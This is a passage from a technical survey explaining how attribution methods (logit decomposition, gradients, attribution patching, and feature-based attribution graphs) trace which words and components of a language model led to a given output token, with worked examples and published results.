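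Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching, which requires new forward passes. Someone with only a saved record can still look for warning signs, because the fraction remaining can be computed from the saved vectors. They can also estimate how much of the erasing heads' output came from the first head. If the first head contributes 1.0 and the part of the erasing heads' output that came from it contributes −0.6, its net contribution is 0.4. The methods below apply this accounting to the entire network.

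### Following each word forward

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits the final vector by input word. At the start, the vector at the position of "Alice" is attributed entirely to "Alice". After that, the method keeps a separate vector at each position for every word whose information has reached that position, plus one for constants that don't come from any word.

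These separate vectors have to pass through steps that normally act on their sum, so the method takes three things from the original run:

- **Normalisation:** it divides every part by the original scale.
- **Attention:** it uses the original attention weights, so each part moves between positions in proportion to them.
- **MLPs:** it replaces each neuron's nonlinear function with a straight line that touches the curve at the neuron's original input.

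The parts then add up exactly to the original logits. To measure a word's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the logits, recompute the probabilities, and see how much the produced token's log-probability falls.

Contributions that add up exactly to the output may not predict what would happen if a word were missing. Suppose a neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If "Alice" contributes 5 to the input and "Bob" contributes −2, the neuron outputs 3. The straight-line rule assigns 5 of that output to "Alice" and −2 to "Bob". But without the contribution from "Alice", the input would be −2 and the output would be zero, so the output would drop by 3 rather than 5.

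Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, also keep the normalisation scale and attention weights fixed, but divide each neuron's output differently. A word's share depends on how strongly its part activates the neuron:

share of a word = *e* to the power of its input to the neuron ÷ the sum of these values over all words

The same neuron then gives almost all its output to "Alice":

| | "Alice" | "Bob" | Sum |
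|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line rule | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| DePass | 2.997 | 0.003 | 3 |
| Actual effect of removing the word's part | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Both rules account for the full output of 3, but neither gets both effects right. DePass assigns only positive shares, so it can't show that "Bob" lowered this neuron's output. Contributions that add up to the logit are therefore weak evidence that the method divided it correctly.

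Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic and support it with experiments. On factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, deleting the 10% of tokens with the highest scores changed the answer's probability by 81% on average, compared with 59% when they used a proportional split inside the MLPs. With a 13-billion-parameter version, deleting the words ranked highest by DePass reduced the answer's probability more than deleting those ranked highest by several gradient and attention methods. When they instead kept only the top-ranked words, the methods performed about equally well.

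The DePass scores also show why the foil matters. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the researchers list separate scores for two possible next tokens, "Paris" and "known". Subtracting one from the other splits the logit difference:

| Word | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
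| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| **Sum** | **17.12** | **12.62** | **4.50** |

"Capital" contributes most to the logit of "Paris", but it also raises the logit of "known". "France" has the largest effect on the choice between "Paris" and "known".

DePass can also trace a direction inside the model instead of a logit. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise when a model's activations reflected false information, traced its output back to words in the prompt, and deleted the words most responsible. On one dataset, a false statement in the prompt cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 58% to 10%. Deleting the words that DePass identified raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method. But the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models on a multiple-choice test.

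Oh and Schuler's evidence is weaker on this point, because they didn't compare their scores with the effects of deleting words. In the model they studied, which had 125 million parameters, the highest-scoring words tended to be ones that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". The highest-scoring words were in a grammatical relationship with the predicted word 56% of the time, compared with 29% for random earlier words in the sentence. But for personal pronouns, the top word was an earlier mention of the same person or thing in only 27% of cases, which was worse than choosing the most recent pronoun (37%).

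A more basic omission is that both methods keep the attention weights fixed, so they give no credit to whatever produced those weights. In the "Alice" prompt, the second "Bob" matters mainly because it changes where the name movers attend, and neither method counts that effect.

### Passing credit backwards

Unpack, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, starts with the terms of direct logit attribution. It passes each component's credit back to the earlier components that shaped its output, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input words.

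At an attention head, the method first divides the credit among the positions the head read. In its most complete version, it then splits each position's credit equally among three routes. The key route leads to components that made the position match the head's query, the query route to components that determined that query, and the value route to components that supplied the content the head copied. The equal split is a design choice that doesn't follow from the model's computation. At an MLP, the method divides the credit among neurons and then among the components that activated them.

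Passing credit back through many layers also creates a numerical problem. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4 to a sum of 1. Dividing each by the sum gives shares of 500% and −400%, and such numbers grow quickly over several layers. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the divisor from falling below 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Here that is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the shares become 69% and −56%. This keeps the numbers stable, but the shares pass on only 14% of the credit. Unlike the contributions in DePass, the final credits need not add up to the logit.

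In GPT-2 small, the best of six versions gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of 100 prompts of the Alice and Bob type, while the other five did so on 1% to 64%. Much of the difference came from a marker at the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention but adds little content. If we ignore the marker, all three versions that follow keys, queries and values score 98% or 99%, and those that follow only keys score 38% to 58%. In the Pythia models, the best version ranked the correct name first on 76% of prompts in the 160-million-parameter model and on every prompt in the four larger models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters.

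A method could rank "Alice" first just by crediting any earlier copy of the output word, so Chen and colleagues also traced the preference for "Bob". They compared the second "Bob", which triggers the heads that suppress that name, with the name in the same position in sentences with three different names. In those sentences, copying alone gave the position about 24% of the positive credit. In the original prompts, the second "Bob" received 7% while the first still received 22%, so the method distinguished the two copies by their roles.

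Chen and colleagues keep negative credit throughout, whereas *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which also passes credit back from a logit, misses suppressive parts such as the negative name movers.

### Why a head looked where it did

ACC++ asks a narrower question, namely which earlier components caused a head to attend to a particular position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the fact that a head computes its match score by multiplying two residual vectors with a fixed matrix:

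match score = vector at the reading position × matrix × vector at the position it reads

A standard technique breaks the matrix into separate directions, and each residual vector is a sum of component outputs. The score therefore splits into many small pieces, one for what each component wrote along each direction. ACC++ ranks these pieces by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly, or about 0.19 for 13 tokens and a factor of 2.5. ACC++ then repeats the process for the attention heads among the components it has found.

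This amounts to a small counterfactual experiment on saved numbers. It shows that the head would have attended less strongly to "Alice" without certain earlier outputs, if everything else at that layer had stayed the same, but not that the model would then have written a different name. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write something that attracted attention, so some chains end at an MLP.

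Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on three tasks in models of up to 2 billion parameters. Its graphs agreed with known circuits about as well as an earlier version's did, but were much smaller. For the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 215 connections instead of 7,086. Removing the pieces of the activations that ACC++ had selected also changed the model's performance on the name task more than removing random pieces did.

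They also found that one model can solve the same task in different ways. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into two groups depending on which name came first. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover used that mark to find the name. When the correct name came first, the same name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended more on the wording of the sentence. (The descriptions of the marks come from a language model, so they are less certain than the groups.)

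### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights record which positions the model read from, so they are the most obvious place to look for influential words. But a single layer's weights are hard to interpret, because the vectors there already mix information from many words. Two older methods, attention rollout and attention flow, combine the weights of all layers by adding up the routes from each word to the answer. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows that the result mostly reflects how early a word appears. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes to the final position from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. In 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest.

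RIFT scores each word by its single best route. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and assigns every step a cost:

cost of moving to another position = 2 ÷ attention weight

cost of staying at the same position = 2 ÷ (1 + the position's attention to itself)

A word's score is 1 divided by the length of its shortest route. A link with a weight of 0.2 adds 10 to the length, while a link with a weight of 0.01 adds 200, so one weak link is enough to give a route a low score.

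Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of replacing words in 576 prompts, using four models of up to 4 billion parameters. They fixed the procedure and the criteria for success before measuring any effects. The average rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the model and type of prompt. For comparison, the effects of two random replacements for the same word had a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. In 115 of 128 prompts with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 words tested.

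Much of this success comes from separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. On the artificial prompts, just labelling the words in the relevant facts would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation was 0.19 to 0.33, though their effects were small and noisy. A more serious limitation is that RIFT never uses the token the model produced. It would give the same scores whether the model wrote "Alice" or "Bob", so it can suggest which words mattered but not which answer they supported.

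### Whether a record is enough

All these methods could work from saved activations if the model's weights are also available, but they need different amounts of data:

| Method | What the record must contain | Further computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Component outputs at the last position | One dot product per component |
| Oh and Schuler's method, DePass | Residual vectors at all layers and positions | Roughly one forward pass per word traced |
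| Unpack | The same | Comparing every component with all later ones |
| ACC++ | The same | Many small recalculations of attention weights |
| RIFT | Attention weights at all layers | A few milliseconds for a short prompt |

In the earlier example, the residual vectors for a 10,000-token conversation take up about 13 GB, and averaged attention weights would take about 8 GB. The software that runs large models often computes attention without ever storing the full table of attention weights. Someone with the residual vectors can recalculate the attention weights, along with the neuron activations and scales.

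Following 13 words forward separately takes roughly 13 times as much arithmetic as the original pass, although grouping words into sentences reduces this. The advantage over a rerun is that the attention weights, scales and neuron activations come from the run that produced the token. Anyone who has to recalculate some of these values can start each layer from its saved vector, so rounding differences don't build up. The parts must also add up to the saved final vector, which checks that the record matches the model's weights.

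These conclusions come from how the methods work. The published experiments didn't test them on records kept by a company that deployed a model.

### How much a known circuit can validate

The evidence for ACC++ and Unpack comes partly from their agreement with the circuit behind "Alice". This agreement is useful because that circuit came from interventions, while these methods use none. A method that missed the name movers would clearly have a problem. But the circuit describes an average over many sentences, and Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. A method could therefore match the average circuit and still be wrong about a particular prompt. It could also be marked wrong for correctly crediting a head that the circuit leaves out.

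Another risk is tuning a method to a known answer. Chen and colleagues chose the version of Unpack, out of six, that had the best results on the name task in GPT-2 small. The Pythia experiments then tested that version on new models, but with the same task.

Interventions on other text are a better test. Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component influenced later ones in 1,000 ordinary sentences, then cut some of these links and measured how much worse the models predicted other text. Among components in the same layer, the scores and the damage had average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. This suggests the scores are informative beyond the name task. However, both measures were averages over many sentences, and the experiment didn't test the final step, dividing credit for one token among the words of its prompt.

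## What gradients show about one prediction

The methods in the last section divide up a logit that the model has already computed. A gradient describes how that logit would respond to a small change, such as a slight shift in the vector for "Alice". One backward pass calculates this response for every word in the prompt and every component in the network, and it can use activations saved from the original forward pass. Removing the word "Alice" is not a small change, so a gradient gives only an estimate of whether the model would have written another name without it, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

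### The gradient of a logit

The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it, has one entry for each number in that vector:

gradient entry = change in the logit ÷ change in that number, for a very small change

Researchers turn these entries into a score for the word in two main ways:

gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries

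gradient × input = sum of (gradient entry × embedding number)

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, and the gradient entries are 4 and 1. The gradient's L1 norm is 5, and gradient × input is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. The norm measures how sensitive the logit is to the word, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether the word raised or lowered the logit. Gradient × input is signed and estimates how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

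A backward pass starts at the logit and works toward the input, multiplying by the local slope at each step. At a matrix multiplication, the slope comes from the weights. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, the slope with respect to each is the other. At a nonlinear function in an MLP, the slope depends on the input the function received. A backward pass therefore needs both the weights and the activations from the forward pass, so someone who has only the text and its probabilities can't run one.

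Computing the gradients can be quick. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. They saved time by computing gradients only for the input embeddings, not for the model's parameters.

Researchers usually take gradients of logits rather than probabilities because the gradient of a probability almost vanishes near 100%. The slope of a token's probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99%.

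### Zero gradient, large effect

Logits can flatten out too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a function's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This happens because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes in x, and at x = 2 those no longer affect the output. Something similar can happen in a language model when a prompt contains more evidence for a token than the model needs.

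Their solution, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many points between the actual input and a neutral baseline:

integrated gradient = (input − baseline) × average gradient on the straight line from baseline to input

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the effect of setting x to 0. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

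Integrated gradients requires running the model on each point on the line, because each is a new input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. For text, they use embeddings of all zeros as the baseline, which doesn't correspond to any real sentence. A record of the original forward pass therefore isn't enough to compute integrated gradients.

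Integrated gradients can still give no credit to an input that affects the output. Take a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. The output is 1. The first number is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit and the second number none. But setting the second number to 0 would also lower the output to 0. Another method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

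### Gradients with a foil

To explain why the model wrote "Alice" rather than "Bob", we can take the gradient of the logit difference:

contrastive gradient = gradient of (logit of "Alice" − logit of "Bob")

The contrastive gradient equals the gradient for "Alice" minus the gradient for "Bob". We can compute its norm or multiply it by the input, as before. Each new foil needs at most one more backward pass and no new forward pass.

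Yin and Neubig, who gave the "barking" example, introduced contrastive versions of both scores in 2022. They tested them on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, which are small and old by current standards. In the grammar tests described earlier, which covered 12 patterns, using a foil generally helped more when the word that determines the correct form was further from the prediction. These tests assume that the model relies on that word, which is plausible but not certain for any given sentence.

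The same study also tested whether the explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 gave the higher probability. Across 4,000 answers, they were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient × input, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version's gain over plain gradient × input was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, accuracy with the contrastive version was only 52.3%, close to chance.

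A third experiment shows most clearly why the choice of foil matters. Yin and Neubig took common words as the produced token, compared each with 10,000 possible foils across 500 sentences, and grouped foils that led to similar explanations. When the produced word was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "man", one group consisted mostly of words for things that aren't alive, such as "ship", "glass" and "smoke". "Black" had one group of other colours and another of words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". Different parts of the prompt seem to determine the gender of a pronoun, whether a noun refers to something alive, and whether "black" refers to a colour or a group of people. An explanation of why the model produced "black" mixes several of these distinctions together if it doesn't name a foil.

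### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that gradients explain the logit's slope and not the logit itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with the whole logit, or a logit difference, and passes it back as credit. At a matrix multiplication, each input receives credit in proportion to what it contributed:

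credit to an input = (input × weight ÷ output) × credit of the output, added up over all outputs

If an output of 3 is the sum of contributions of 5 and −2 and carries 6 units of credit, it passes 10 units back to the first contribution and −4 to the second. Nonlinear functions pass their credit on unchanged, and the normalisation scale stays at its original value. A modified backward pass can implement these rules, so the method needs the same record as a gradient.

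How to treat attention is more disputed. An earlier version for transformers holds the attention weights fixed, so, like DePass, it gives no credit to the queries and keys that produced them. A newer version, AttnLRP, gives half the credit to the attention weight and half to the value it multiplies, then uses gradient × input to pass the first half back to the queries and keys. Some credit is lost at this step because the softmax that produces attention weights has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

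Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. This matters less if we want to know how one particular network arrived at a token, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. But it does mean the scores depend partly on the propagation rules and on details of the architecture. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's soundness in modern transformers as largely unexamined.

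*Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, describes a more recent variation. The method starts with the stored vector for the produced token and passes it back through the layers, with the activations held fixed. This gives a new target vector at each point, and the score of a word or component is the dot product of its output with that target. One path follows the content that moves through the network, such as the values that attention heads copy. The other follows what controls this movement, including queries, keys and the gates that scale each neuron.

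The method gives equal weight to content and control as a compromise. In the version now titled *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, scores for input words were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while scores for components were most accurate with about 20%.

The same version reports deletion tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the probability of the correct token twice, first with the highest-scoring words replaced by zeros and then with only those words kept. The table shows the second probability minus the first, summed over different numbers of words, so higher is better.

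| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The largest gain was on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment. When one passage contained the answer, averaging the attention from the last token did almost as well. Gradient × input was no better than random on two of the three tasks.

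Comparing Dual Path Attribution with exact activation patching is more relevant to tracing a cause. The researchers used both methods to score all 1,024 attention heads on 200 prompts of the Alice and Bob type. The scores correlated at 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Among heads with a real effect, the two methods always agreed on whether the head helped or hurt. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary. On long passages, Dual Path Attribution took 129 seconds and exact patching took 5,371.

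### Sensitivity without a target

Jacobian Scopes are closer to ordinary gradients. For each input word, Liu and colleagues measure how far a small change in its embedding could move the model's final vector in a chosen direction. They propose three directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the stored vector of one token, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small move would change the whole set of probabilities most.
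- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of the final vector itself, whose length controls how concentrated the probabilities are.

Each gradient takes a single backward pass to compute. In one demonstration on a small Llama model, a gradient method called Semantic Scope traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets. One dataset consists of stories whose last word depends on clues scattered over several sentences, and the other of German passages with English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope did significantly better than the best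 of the older gradient methods. Of the remaining two, one was inconclusive and integrated gradients did better in the other.

Most of the improvements are modest. On the stories, the smallest Llama model scored 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with gradient × input and 0.26 with random deletion. The comparison slightly favours the new methods, because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods. Gradient × input also did far better than random here, unlike in the table above. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so a good result for a gradient method in one setting may not carry over to another.

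Fisher and Temperature Scope did best even though neither uses the token that the model produced. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend on the same words that shift all the probabilities. For our question, this is a reason for caution about the test, which involves deleting words and measuring how far one probability falls. A method can do well on it by finding words that matter in any way, even if it can't tell words that favour "Alice" over "Bob" from words that support both. Using the difference between the two names' vectors as the direction would restore the comparison with the foil, but the main test didn't include that version.

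### Tokens that follow a long chain of reasoning

When a model reasons at length before it answers, the words nearest the answer receive most of the credit. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, using AttnLRP on an 8-billion-parameter model that had to find several items hidden in a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring 10% of prompt words included 26% of the important ones when the model answered directly, but less than 10% of them when it reasoned first.

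This result isn't wrong, since the answer did depend directly on the reasoning. But someone who asks why the model gave that answer often wants to know what in the prompt led to the reasoning. Pan and colleagues therefore trace the credit in two steps with a method called FlashTrace. The first step divides the credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning. The second treats the reasoning as the thing to explain, giving more weight to the words that mattered most in the first step. With invented numbers, suppose the prompt receives 10% of the credit in the first step and the reasoning 90%. If 30% of the credit in the second step goes to the prompt, the prompt's total is

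0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37

FlashTrace doesn't use gradients. Within each layer, it measures how much smaller the resulting vector would be without a given contribution:

score = size of the vector − size of the vector without the contribution, or 0 if this is negative

where size is the sum of absolute values. Since attention adds up its inputs, the method can add up the attention weights for a whole passage first and treat the passage as a single target. For a passage of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. The calculation uses the residual vectors and attention weights of the original pass, so it could work from a sufficiently detailed record.

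On problems that require following a variable through several assignments, FlashTrace placed between 51% and 76% of the important words in its top 10%, while no other method exceeded 26%. The advantage was much smaller on simple retrieval, where an older method sometimes did slightly better. On mathematics problems, FlashTrace and the next best method scored nearly the same on one of the two deletion tests (0.348 and 0.354, where lower is better).

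Pan and colleagues describe their scores as contributions of information, not causal effects. Adding a second step doesn't change this. It can show that a sentence in the prompt fed into the reasoning that fed into the answer, but the model might have reached the same answer without that sentence.

### Estimating every patch at once

Gradients can also estimate the results of activation patching. The gradient with respect to a component's output shows how the logit difference responds to small changes in that output. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives an estimate:

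estimated change in logit difference = gradient · (replacement activation − original activation)

This method, called attribution patching, gets the gradients for all components from one backward pass through the saved activations of the original prompt. Getting the replacement activations takes one forward pass on the contrasting prompt, or none if the replacements are zeros or stored averages. Exact patching, by comparison, needs a separate forward pass for every head. Unlike direct logit attribution, attribution patching includes effects that pass through later layers in its estimate.

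It treats those later layers as if they responded in straight lines, however. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the resulting error. Its main part is usually the second-order term:

second-order term = ½ × change × curvature × change

The curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the activation moves towards its replacement. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, but some earlier corrections used only the local curvature, which is that of the component being patched. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors of more than 750%.

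They instead calculate the second-order term for the whole network and add it to the estimate. This takes one more backward pass, through the calculation of the gradient itself. The size of the term also gives a warning:

reliability score = size of the second-order term ÷ size of the original estimate

Suppose attribution patching predicts that replacing a head's output would lower the logit difference by 2.0, and the second-order term is +1.5. The corrected prediction is a drop of 0.5, and the reliability score is 0.75. A score near 0 suggests the original estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate.

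If the change is large, even the second-order term can be misleading. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five steps |
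|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The single correction uses the gradient and curvature at the original activation, so in principle it works from a saved record. The five-step version needs activations that never occurred in the original run, and the model must recompute everything after the patched component for each step. This difference matters most in the last row, where the single correction more than doubled the error and only new computation reduced it. On factual prompts, neither version came close to the true effects.

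Such errors can leave an important head out of an explanation. Exact patching ranked one head in GPT-2's circuit for the name task 7th by its effect on the answer. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised it to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly signaled that the original estimate was unreliable.

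The warning is less precise in general. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The warning is more useful for choosing which components to test with exact patching than for deciding that an estimate is wrong.

### Learning which components matter

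Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use gradients to learn a ranking of components from many examples. They start with a score of zero for every component and a collection of prompt pairs like those used in activation patching. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a pair of prompts and a random number *k* of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, with higher weights for higher scores.
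3. Run the model on the original prompt, but mix each component's output with its output on the contrasting prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and use a backward pass to adjust the scores.

Because *k* varies, the same scores have to work for small and large sets of components, so the best ten components include the best five. The first training step alone is equivalent to a form of gradient × input, and averaging over many possible first steps gives a form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects the scores using their measured effect on the answer.

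The method came first on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the benchmark measures how much of the original logit difference remains when the model keeps only the chosen components, so a set that preserved it exactly would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the chosen components favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. They leave out components that worked against that answer in the original run, such as the negative name movers in the "Alice" circuit. Arora and colleagues recognise this weakness and add a second measure, based on how often small sets of components still give the original answer, and their method did well on that too.

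Matryoshka attribution finds components that matter across a set of similar prompts, not for a single token, and it requires thousands of new runs. It can also rank changes to a model's weights. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values stopped the model from refusing requests, while its other abilities remained. This links a general behavior to a small part of the weight changes, but it doesn't show why the model refused one particular request.

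## Attribution graphs built from learned features or neurons

An attribution graph is a diagram of how units with recognisable meanings influenced each other and the output on one prompt. It is meant to separate the steps that led to an answer, whereas a ranked list of attention heads and MLPs shows only where in the model the answer came from. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and we learn that one MLP added 2.0 to the logit for "Austin". That MLP might have identified the state, looked up the capital or merely detected that the sentence needs a city name.

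To get readable units, researchers usually train a second network to imitate parts of the language model. The graph then describes the second network, so they have to check separately whether the original model works the same way.

### What a learned feature is

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious choice of neurons as units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

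The meaningful unit may be a pattern across neurons, called a feature, which another network can learn to pick out. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Only a small fraction of them are active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly and by checking which tokens it makes more likely.

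The first networks of this kind, sparse autoencoders, rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. These features describe what the model represents at one point in the network, but not how it computed that representation. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using features in place of neurons, so we can calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer.

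### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

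feature activation = threshold function (feature's input vector · residual vector)

predicted MLP output = sum over features in this and earlier layers of (activation × feature's output vector for this layer)

The threshold function returns zero for small inputs and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training reduces the difference between predicted and real MLP outputs and penalizes having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. On average, 235 of its features were active per token.

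Substituting the predictions for the real MLPs produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. A replacement model that disagrees this often is a poor basis for explaining a single token, so the next step is to correct it for the prompt being studied.

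This corrected version, the local replacement model, keeps the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed at their values from the original run. It also adds an error term to each predicted MLP output to make up the difference from the real one. These corrections guarantee that its logits match the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point but can differ from the curve elsewhere.

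With these values fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next. The link from feature A to feature B, known as an edge, is

edge = activation of A × weight from A to B

where the weight adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. A backward pass from B gives all the edges into B at once. They add up to B's input before the threshold. With invented numbers, the edges into a feature that promotes "Austin" might be:

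| Source | Edge |
|---|---|
| "Texas" features | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" features | 1.2 |
| Other features | −0.5 |
| Error terms | 0.3 |
| **Input to "say Austin"** | **3.0** |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. The method ignores the signs of the edges and converts them to shares of each node's input. The absolute values above add up to 4.0, so "Texas" has a share of 50%. If "say Austin" has a 40% share of the input to the "Austin" logit, this path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A node's total influence is the sum over all its paths, and the default setting keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a setting of 95%. Because the method ignores signs, a feature that made the token less likely can also rank as highly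 influential.

A graph can include several candidate tokens, which helps when the question is why the model wrote one token rather than another. The 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features related to the words "plays" and "sport" raised the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan led to basketball-related features that raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Only the path from Michael Jordan explains why the model wrote "basketball" rather than "football".

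### The steps behind "Austin"

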